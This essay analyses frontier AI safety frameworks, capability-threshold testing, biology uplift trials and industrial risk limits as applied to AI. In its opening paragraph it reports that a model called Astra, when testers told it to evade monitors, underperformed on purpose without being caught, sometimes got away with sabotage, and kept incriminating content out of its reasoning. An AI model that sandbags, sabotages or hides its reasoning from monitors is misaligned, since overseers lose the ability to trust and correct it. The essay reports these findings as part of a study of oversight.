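The company released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reports that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that these results came largely from tests in which people had instructed the model to hide, and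 that Astra broke fewer security rules than Sol overall. But the monitors are meant to catch a model that hides without being told to because its training has failed, and they may not work in that case.

A Critical rating, then, required OpenAI to satisfy itself that its safeguards were good enough, not to keep the model off the market. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, had complained that the company made few firm commitments about how sure it had to be and had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. When Astra arrived, OpenAI had to put much of that response together within a few weeks. It is also unclear how the company's internal checks had changed by then. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI insisted that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI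 preparedness team*).

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dated from 2023, and models were now reaching levels that its writers had only imagined. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026, but it has described parts of its new practice.

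In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that engineers make for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify it. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. OpenAI was also training its frontier models without live internet access and had held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

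When nobody is sure whether a model is dangerous, a company using a capability threshold keeps working until someone finds a dangerous ability, whereas a company using safety cases stops until someone shows that it is safe to continue. A badly designed test is dangerous under a threshold because the company may miss the ability and carry on. If safety cases were rigorous, the same test would mostly cause delay.

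The rewrite may have less legal force than it seems. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it complies with Californian and European law. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider practices, some of which go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic has split its documents in a similar way. California may therefore be unable to fine a developer for breaking a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy.

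### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released later in September, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. This finding caused much less upheaval because since May 2025 the company had been running safeguards against weapons misuse by people with modest resources, and it could keep using and improving them. OpenAI had to build new protections for Astra while the model was waiting for release.

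The two findings concern different dangers, and each company set its own thresholds, so the fact that "Critical" sounds worse than "CB-1" doesn't mean Astra is the more dangerous model. A model could fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity and still give a beginner serious help with a biological virus.

Anthropic has the most difficulty deciding that a model has *not* reached a threshold. In February 2026 it concluded that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Like OpenAI in August, it chose to act before it had a definite answer, which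 tests may not be able to provide.

Anthropic may have gone further since then. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report, says that the company activated part of its policy in November. This evidence is thin, but it is reason not to assume that the Opus 5.5 finding is Anthropic's latest position.

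### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy came close to requiring the company to halt training or deployment when safeguards were inadequate. When Anthropic updated the policy in October 2024, it reaffirmed its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A later version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the matching safeguards were ready.

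Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the most demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic does not promise to adopt alone. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a Semafor article from that month, reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but any company can do that, and the clarification does not commit Anthropic to pausing.

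Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a published roadmap of safety goals, and it publicly grades its own progress. It also reports on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to hold the company to its public mission, has been able to request such a review and must approve the reviewers.

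Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- *The thresholds turned out to be blurry.* Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, and it found that "we are not sure" persuades hardly anyone.
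- *Governments moved slowly.* In Anthropic's view, politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little ground at the federal level in the United States.
- *One company can't meet the highest standards alone.* Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting models from theft by the most capable state hackers. RAND judged that level of security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

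Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy, and it deserves some credit for weakening the rule openly.

The RAND finding is a real difficulty, because a company that promises the impossible will eventually either break its promise or stop work for good. Blurry thresholds are a weaker reason. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed one, it used to apply the safeguards anyway, and by its own account this worked, because the ASL-3 protections were feasible and affordable. That uncertainty explains why Anthropic failed to persuade others, but it is a reason for Anthropic to keep a margin of safety rather than to loosen its own commitments.

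The strongest argument against the change is that, by Anthropic's own account, requiring safeguards before a launch drove it to develop better classifiers. A goal it can miss without consequence should push it less. Anthropic replies that public goals can create similar pressure, and some early evidence supports this. It planned to build an automated system by January 2027 that could find ways around its weapons filters as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it finished in October. But Anthropic chose the goal, was moderately confident of reaching it, and judged for itself whether it had succeeded. Another goal was only to launch some ambitious security projects, which it did within weeks. Neither result shows whether Anthropic would give up a valuable model if safety required it.

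### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's restraint, like Anthropic's, depends on what other companies do. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped a rule against releasing any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Meta's word "uniquely" can also make its restraint depend on what others do.

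This is reasonable for a single company, up to a point. If an equally dangerous model is already on sale, withholding another prevents less harm and sends customers to the less careful firm. Withholding it still prevents some harm, because each additional model gives attackers another set of safeguards to try to get past. And if several companies reason this way, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues warned of this before Anthropic changed its policy.

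Anthropic and OpenAI now both want common rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Before a model passed one of these limits, its developer would have to prove that the safeguards were adequate. For the first limit, the developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model, which had become harder with Astra. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits.

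It proposed to set them mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little computing to measure and doesn't depend on anyone's list of dangers. However, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI also calculated its published figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. For rivals to hold back because of a shared limit, they will need a number they can verify in one another's models.

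## How can anyone tell that a threshold has been crossed?

Testers have to infer whether a model has a dangerous capability, because they cannot observe it directly. They set the model tasks, or watch people attempt tasks with its help, and infer from the results what it could do if someone misused it. The inference can produce a *missed crossing*, where testers clear a model that is over the threshold, or a *false alarm*, where they report a crossing although the model is below it.

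A false alarm mostly hurts the developer, because the developer delays a launch or builds unnecessary safeguards, while a missed crossing mostly hurts the public. A developer that runs its own tests therefore has a financial reason to worry more about false alarms. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, calls for ways to hold developers responsible for their risk assessments, particularly when they miss a crossing.

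### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a national institute tests 200 models over several years, and 20 of them are over the threshold. The test flags 80 per cent of the models over the threshold (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those below it.

The institute flags 16 of the 20 dangerous models and 18 of the 180 safe ones, so fewer than half of the 34 models it flags are dangerous. Of the 166 models it clears, 4 (2.4 per cent) are dangerous.

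That last figure depends heavily on the prior probability, the chance that a model is over the threshold before anyone tests it. Here it was 10 per cent. If later models are more capable and half of them are over the threshold, the same test misses 20 dangerous models and clears 90 safe ones. Passing is then much less reassuring, because a model that passes has an 18 per cent chance of being dangerous.

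In practice nobody knows the prior probability. Jackson and colleagues describe a Bayesian network as one way to handle this. It links the probabilities of the steps leading to a harm so that analysts can revise them as test results and incident reports come in. The network still needs initial estimates from experts, which are hard to calibrate.

The institute can add a safety margin by flagging models at a lower score. Suppose it then flags 95 per cent of the dangerous models, but also 30 per cent of the safe ones.

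| Models over the threshold | Safety margin | Missed crossings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 200 | No | 4 | 18 |
| 20 of 200 | Yes | 1 | 54 |
| 100 of 200 | No | 20 | 10 |
| 100 of 200 | Yes | 5 | 30 |

When few models are dangerous, the margin prevents 3 missed crossings and causes 36 extra false alarms, or 12 false alarms for each missed crossing prevented. It is therefore worth having if a missed crossing is more than 12 times as bad as a false alarm. When half the models are dangerous, the ratio falls to 20 extra false alarms for 15 missed crossings prevented. If a false alarm means a few weeks' delay and a missed crossing could help someone kill thousands of people, the margin is easy to justify in both cases. It is harder to justify if every alarm ends a project permanently. A margin reduces missed crossings only by adding false alarms, so reducing both requires a better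 test.

A margin also has to cover any abilities the model gains after the test. Kasirzadeh notes that under Anthropic's first policy, testers repeated their evaluations each time training compute rose fourfold, so a model had to be far enough below the threshold at one test that it would not cross it before the next. After release, users can add abilities by connecting a model to other software or training it further. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test.

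### A trial with 153 beginners

A test can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. Kasirzadeh distinguishes reliability, whether repeated measurements agree, from validity, whether they capture what the tester cares about. Biology exam questions can be highly reliable. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But it was unclear whether a beginner could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

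*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

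The researchers decided in advance to judge the trial mainly by how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) did so.

We can learn very little about a model from nine successes among 153 people. The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would finish. Given the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The institute's hypothetical test, which misses one dangerous model in five, is far more sensitive.

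Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95 per cent credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that if the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true multiplier lies in that range.

If 20 per cent of beginners complete a task with the internet alone, AI access would cut that rate to 15 per cent at the bottom of the range, perhaps because the advice was misleading. It would change nothing at a multiplier of 1 and raise the rate to 52 per cent at the top. A regulator would want to respond very differently to these possibilities, but the trial cannot separate them, so "no significant difference" does not mean that the models gave no help. The pooled probability of at least some benefit is 85.5 per cent, though that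 benefit could be tiny. A fivefold increase looks very unlikely for these models and users, based on the pooled estimate.

Other results suggest that AI helped modestly. The AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In the cell-culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. But people who used the models more did no better at that task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

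Novices gained far more on biology problems that can be solved at a computer than on laboratory work. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. That result would clearly cross a twofold threshold, while the laboratory results leave open whether it has been crossed. Which result matters more depends on whether planning or hands-on work stops an attacker, and on who the attacker is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that calls the laboratory evidence mixed, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers.

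None of this measures what a model released in 2026 can do, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials for one task, but only 12 completed it, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later study of the participants' conversations and notebooks, gives a more specific reason for caution. It found that only 29 people had gone on to combine materials and a method in a way that could have worked. Many of the others had failed at a planning step that needed no manual skill, and on which the models often gave bad advice.

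Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. That prediction is plausible, but better advice on one step may only help more beginners reach a later step where they fail.

### How large an increase should count?

Even a perfect trial would not settle how much help is too much. Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguish a "minimal" increase in risk, which testers can detect but society can tolerate, from a "substantial" one. They recommend setting the limit for intolerable risk at about the substantial level, which leaves some room before the increase becomes severe.

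One proposal gives illustrative thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross the limit if it raised an attacker's chance of success at any stage of an attack, or the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan, by at least 25 percentage points. If testers instead compare people with experts, the limit would be crossed when the model took a non-expert halfway to expert level, provided the gain was at least 10 points. The threshold is set below expert level because waiting until beginners matched experts would leave no safety margin.

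They want an especially wide margin for models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) the developer intends to publish, because anyone can then retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. For similar reasons, they argue that some limits should apply to what a model could do without safeguards.

A stricter rule could forbid any increase that testers can detect. Raman and colleagues reject this because it would penalize developers who measure carefully. A large enough trial can also find a statistically significant effect too small to matter. Raman and colleagues still think a small increase should prompt further testing and early work on safeguards, since it may be a sign of other dangerous abilities.

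The distinction is useful, but the 25-point figure has a weak basis. Raman and colleagues chose it to roughly match a warning level that Anthropic had used, rather than deriving it from an estimate of deaths. It also works badly for tasks at which almost everyone fails. A model that raised an attacker's chance of success from 1 to 20 per cent would stay under the limit, although each attempt would be 20 times as likely to succeed. A limit set as a ratio would catch that case, but it would also be triggered by a change from one in a million to three in a million. A rule-maker can avoid both problems by stating the limit both in percentage points and as a ratio.

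An increase in skill also need not produce an equal increase in danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only the forecasters' judgement, but it fits the fact that an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

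### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is as uncertain as it was in the biology trial, the decision depends on the burden of proof, that is, whether to act only when someone has shown that the model is over the limit or to act unless someone has ruled that out. Raman and colleagues describe a related choice about whether testers compare the limit with the average uplift or with the upper end of its confidence interval.

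The next table applies both rules to Hong and colleagues' results. As in the toxin example, the results show danger only if the whole interval lies above the limit, and rule it out only if the whole interval lies below. The last row uses the cell-culture task, where the gain was about 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly −2 to 29 by a standard calculation. Growing cells is an ordinary laboratory skill, not a stage of an attack, so this row only illustrates the arithmetic.

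| Result | Limit | Act when danger is shown | Act unless danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical task: 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) | 2 times | No action | Action |
| Typical task: 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) | 3 times | No action | No action |
| Cell culture: 14 points (−2 to 29) | 25 points | No action | Action |

Two officials could agree on every number in the first row and still reach opposite decisions. In the second row, even the stricter burden does not lead to action, because the trial was informative enough to rule out a threefold effect.

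Kasirzadeh favours the stricter burden of proof for the most capable systems. She argues that governance should consider following the precautionary principle until tests become much more dependable. Under that principle, whoever proposes a possibly harmful action has to show that it is safe. Developers would put models in a higher safety class at lower estimated risk, test them for longer and release them in stages. Raman and colleagues also want developers to demonstrate safety, and add that governments would need enough expertise to check the claims. OpenAI applied this burden of proof in August 2026, when it tightened security around Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level.

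Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much testing developers do. If a regulator has to show danger, a developer benefits from small, imprecise trials, because they produce wide confidence intervals that rarely lie entirely above the limit. A developer that has to rule out danger has a reason to pay for a large trial.

That trial could be very large. Suppose a model gives no help at all, and 6.6 per cent of people in each group complete the core tasks. To have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate, the developer would need about 900 volunteers, six times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Easier tasks require fewer volunteers, but they reveal less about the difficult steps that stop most attackers. A strict burden of proof can therefore hold back harmless models for a long time, so a rule-maker who adopts one should specify in advance what evidence would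 be enough.

Raman and colleagues sensibly suggest a larger sample when an interval overlaps the limit, but someone still has to decide whether the model stays on sale in the meantime. The stricter burden makes most sense where a wrong decision would be permanent. A company can end a delay or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights.

### Compared with what?

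Every uplift figure depends on a baseline. Hong and colleagues compared people using AI models with people using the internet, so their result bears on marginal risk, the added danger that California's working group advised lawmakers to focus on.

The baseline moves once an AI model is on the market, because a developer can compare its next model with that one instead of with a search engine. Suppose a beginner has a 2 per cent chance of completing some dangerous task with a search engine, and a regulator blocks any model that raises the chance by half or more over the best model already available. Five models come out in turn, each multiplying the chance by 1.4. All five pass, and the beginner's chance climbs from 2 per cent to 2.8, 3.9, 5.5, 7.7 and finally 10.8 per cent, more than five times the original figure. If the regulator had kept the search engine as the baseline and blocked any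 model that at least doubled the original 2 per cent, it would have stopped the third model.

Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope. They accept that comparing a new model with existing ones can be informative, but object to making that the only comparison. In their view, having dangerous models already in circulation does not excuse adding another.

Defenders of the moving baseline can reply that it correctly measures what a single decision will change. If the fourth model is free to download, blocking the fifth keeps the beginner's chance at 7.7 per cent instead of 10.8, but does not return it to 2 per cent. A regulator that credited the ban with preventing the whole rise from 2 to 10.8 per cent would overstate its benefit, and might impose a large cost on one company to prevent a small part of the danger.

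This reply works for one release considered alone, after the earlier ones have become irreversible, but not for a standing rule, because the same rule allowed the earlier models. It is also weaker when the existing models run on their developers' servers, since a regulator could still require better safeguards on all of them. Raman and colleagues are therefore strictest about published weights. They argue that a developer should not justify one open release by citing its previous one, because each release permanently raises the baseline for the next.

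A rule-maker can use both a fixed baseline and a current one. The fixed baseline shows how far total risk has risen and can determine when safeguards become compulsory, while the current one is used to estimate how much risk a particular release would add. According to Raman and colleagues, Anthropic's October 2024 policy used the information on the web in 2023 as a fixed baseline for weapons.

Fixed baselines become harder to test against as AI spreads. To create a group with internet access but no AI, Hong and colleagues had to block AI tools on participants' devices and the laboratory's network, including the AI summaries in search results. Even so, 4 of the group's 76 members reported occasionally using AI tools. Excluding them did not change the conclusions, but it will become harder to find volunteers who can represent people as they were before chatbots.

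## What probability of catastrophe would be tolerated?

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given amount of harm over a given period. A government might rule, for example, that no AI system may add more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people or more. A limit on uplift, by contrast, restricts only how much a model may help an attacker. Regulators of reactors, aircraft and chemical plants have used risk thresholds for decades.

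*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, explains how to write such a limit for AI. (The organisers' account of the Paris discussion has the same title.) Every part of the wording affects how strict the limit is. Under aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year could have one such failure every 20 years on average, which is far looser than a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. A 12-month period would suit AI companies' planning, but a group might need several years to build a biological weapon, and the harm would then fall outside the period.

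The rule-maker also has to decide which locations and causes of harm the limit covers. US nuclear regulators look at the population within 50 miles of a plant, but an AI company's customers, and anyone they harm, could be anywhere. A limit might count harm by criminals who use a model but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to it.

### From a risk limit to a capability test

A developer can apply a risk threshold directly by estimating the risk of a planned release and adding safeguards until the estimate falls below the threshold. Most industries work this way. Koessler and colleagues recommend that, for now, companies instead use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them.

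Suppose a government adopts the 1-in-10,000 rule above. Its analysts think that two groups a decade try to make a contagious weapon, that each has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding, and that one success in ten kills 1,000 people or more. The yearly chance of such an attack is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 2 in 10,000. The rule allows AI to add at most another 1 in 10,000, so the capability threshold is a rise in each group's chance of success from 1 to 1.5 per cent. If safeguards would keep nine groups in ten from getting the model's help, the developer could release a model able to raise the chance to 6 per cent for a group that does get it.

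If two groups try every year instead of every decade, a model without safeguards can raise the chance of success only from 1 to 1.05 per cent before it crosses the threshold. Detecting that difference reliably would take a trial of over a million volunteers. The threshold is ten times stricter because of a change in how often groups try, which is the figure the analysts are least sure of.

This is the main reason Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them. There are few past incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. Developers know what their models can do, but governments know more about who might want to misuse them, so a developer working through the example above would have to guess the number of groups. Instead of an automatic halt after a breach, Koessler and colleagues suggest steps such as running further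 tests or notifying the board or a regulator, who might have a veto.

A rough risk threshold still has advantages over none. It measures different dangers in the same units, so a company is less likely to accept a hundred times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. It also makes the company decide how much risk is acceptable before it has a finished product to defend. However, a fixed limit gives the developer an incentive to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues propose having separate assessors estimate separate steps of an attack and having regulators check the results. That should make deliberate underestimation harder, though it won't help if all the assessors are equally ignorant.

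Experts once raised similar doubts about nuclear power. According to Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), many believed that the risks were too uncertain to quantify and too difficult for the public to grasp. HSE published figures anyway because it thought people were entitled to an accurate account of the risks. This is a good precedent for trying to estimate the risks of AI, but it doesn't make the estimates any more reliable.

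### Limits in other industries

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) divides risks into three zones. For a member of the public, HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The upper limit for the public comes from HSE's work on nuclear power stations. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000.

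*Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says that in the middle zone an operator has to keep adding safety measures until the money, time or trouble of adding more would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Whether the operator can afford them makes no difference.

In practice, the duty to keep reducing risk once it is below the upper limit matters more than the limit itself, which HSE says rarely has any effect. In 1999/2000, a British construction worker's yearly risk of death at work was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. An AI rule that copied only the upper limit would leave out this duty.

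The next table includes HSE's figures and several limits that Koessler and colleagues collected from other regulators.

| Field | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK, risk to one member of the public | Death | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| UK, major industrial site | One accident killing 50 or more | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |
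| UK, transport of dangerous substances | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1,000 deaths | Unacceptable above 1 in a billion a year |
| Dutch nuclear power | 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion a year |

For an event that kills 1,000 people, the British transport limit is 100,000 times looser than the Swiss one. Few of these limits come from systematically weighing costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had apparently copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many use 1 in a million for the risk to an individual. Shipping regulators were a notable exception: they calculated aviation's benefit per death, using airline revenue to measure benefit, and applied the same ratio to ships. That method would suit AI badly, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to society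 than any company earns from it.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on the risk to each individual doesn't account for how many people die in the same accident. Safety engineers show this with an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and require a site's curve to stay below it.

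HSE's 50-death criterion is a single point on such a graph. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) notes that one point cannot define a line. HSE later drew the line in *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, its since-withdrawn guidance for sites with major accident hazards. The guidance assumes that the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, so an accident with ten times the deaths may happen one-tenth as often.

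A hypothetical chemical site has three possible accidents. One kills 5 people and happens once in 1,000 years on average. The others kill 60 and 400 people, and each happens once in 20,000 years. Accidents with 50 or more deaths therefore happen once in 10,000 years, half as often as HSE's point allows. But the site still breaches the line, which allows accidents with 400 or more deaths only once in 40,000 years.

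The proportional rule gives the same weight to every expected death. Fifty deaths once in 5,000 years average one death a century, and so do 500 deaths once in 50,000 years. Some regulators are stricter about large accidents because they consider one large accident worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. The Dutch nuclear rule allows an accident that kills ten times as many people only one-hundredth as often. One reason for a steeper rule like this is that a large accident can overwhelm hospitals and destroy a whole community. But a regulator who follows it may spend more to save 100 people in one disaster than 100 people in ten smaller ones. HSE noted in its guidance that researchers had questioned building this aversion to large accidents into the mathematics, and it told inspectors to use expected deaths.

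HSE would not necessarily close a site even if its risk was "intolerable". The criteria are not law, and under the later guidance HSE did not enforce reductions in purely societal risks, meaning risks to a group as opposed to any one individual. By 2009 about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites exceeded the 50-death criterion. HSE said in June 2025 that it was republishing its framework online and did not intend to change the principles.

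### Stretching the line to eight billion deaths

If the UK line were extended to the whole of humanity, the limit would be 1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000, which is about 1.25 in a trillion a year, or 1 in 800 billion. The table compares the UK line with the Dutch rule and includes the earlier example of a pandemic with three million deaths.

| Deaths | UK line (falls in proportion) | Dutch nuclear rule (falls with the square) |
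|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 2.5 million a year |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 3 million | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 9 quadrillion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 6.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

The two rules differ by a factor of 500 at 50 deaths and by a factor of 80 billion at extinction. Most of the difference at extinction comes from the slope, which regulators chose with local accidents in mind.

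The HSE criterion is also a weak starting point. HSE based it on the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk that remained after improvements to be just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Extending it to human extinction means multiplying the number of deaths by 160 million.

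Another problem is that the UK criterion applies to one site, while AI is a worldwide technology with much larger possible benefits. One could argue that AI should instead be compared with all 1,400 British sites together. Adding up the risk allowed at each site would raise the limit for extinction to about 1 in 570 million a year. A reason for a lower limit is that extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, which a count of eight billion deaths leaves out.

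No one could show that a technology met a limit of 1 in 800 billion, either. The estimate would have to come from a model of how things go wrong, and even a one-in-a-million chance that the model had missed something fatal could outweigh the calculated risk. So the extrapolation can't supply a usable limit. It is more useful for checking how far other proposals depart from the way regulators normally treat large accidents.

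### The 0.002 per cent proposal

One proposal from late 2024, for a conditional AI treaty, does include a limit. Member states would halt potentially unsafe training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Developers could still build more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for instance, 0.002 per cent a year, which the proposal described as the threshold that society accepts for nuclear reactors.

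The figure equals 1 in 50,000 a year. This is in the same general range as the British limits for an individual's risk of death (1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million) and the Dutch nuclear limit for ten deaths (1 in 100,000), though it matches none of them and those limits concern accidents with mostly local victims. On the UK line, 1 in 50,000 is the limit for an accident that kills 500 people. If that line is extended to the death of everyone, the figure is 16 million times looser than the line, and still about 11,000 times looser after allowing for 1,400 sites.

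The analogy works better for individual risk. If loss of control would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying that way would be 1 in 50,000 per year, a fifth of HSE's limit for a member of the public. By that standard the risk would be tolerable, provided developers kept reducing it where practicable. But under an individual limit, a person's death counts the same whether or not anyone else survives. HSE uses separate criteria for accidents with many deaths because a low risk to each person can still add up to a total risk that society won't accept.

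With eight billion people alive, a 0.002 per cent yearly chance of extinction equals 160,000 expected deaths a year. That assumes that every loss of control kills everyone. If only one in ten killed everyone and the rest killed nobody, the figure would be 16,000.

Small yearly risks also accumulate. If the yearly probability stays constant at *p*, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A yearly probability of 0.002 per cent therefore becomes about 0.2 per cent over a century. The next table gives the same calculation for the other limits, although no regulator meant them to apply to extinction.

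| Yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths a year | Chance over a century | Chance over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (HSE's upper limit for one person) | 800,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 50,000 (the treaty proposal) | 160,000 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1 in a million (HSE's "broadly acceptable" level) | 8,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 800 billion (the stretched UK line) | 0.01 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 800 million |

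These totals depend on whether the limit applies to each model, each company or the whole world, so a treaty would have to specify which. If ten developers could each impose a separate risk of 0.002 per cent a year, the chance of catastrophe over a century would be about 2 per cent.

The risk from AI may also vary more from year to year than the risk from reactors. It might be concentrated in the few years when developers first build systems that could escape control. A single year at 0.2 per cent followed by no further risk carries the same total risk as a century at 0.002 per cent a year, but only the century would comply with the yearly limit. A rule-maker who cares about total risk should limit it as well as the yearly risk. ONR already expects nuclear operators to consider the whole life of a project and to protect both present and future generations.

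Developers also cannot yet prove that they meet the limit. A developer would need about 150,000 years without a failure to show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a yearly risk is below 0.002 per cent. Nuclear engineers instead calculate risk part by part, but this method does not yet work for general-purpose AI. The limit would therefore act as a ban for now if a regulator demanded proof, but might restrain very little if the regulator accepted the developer's best guess.

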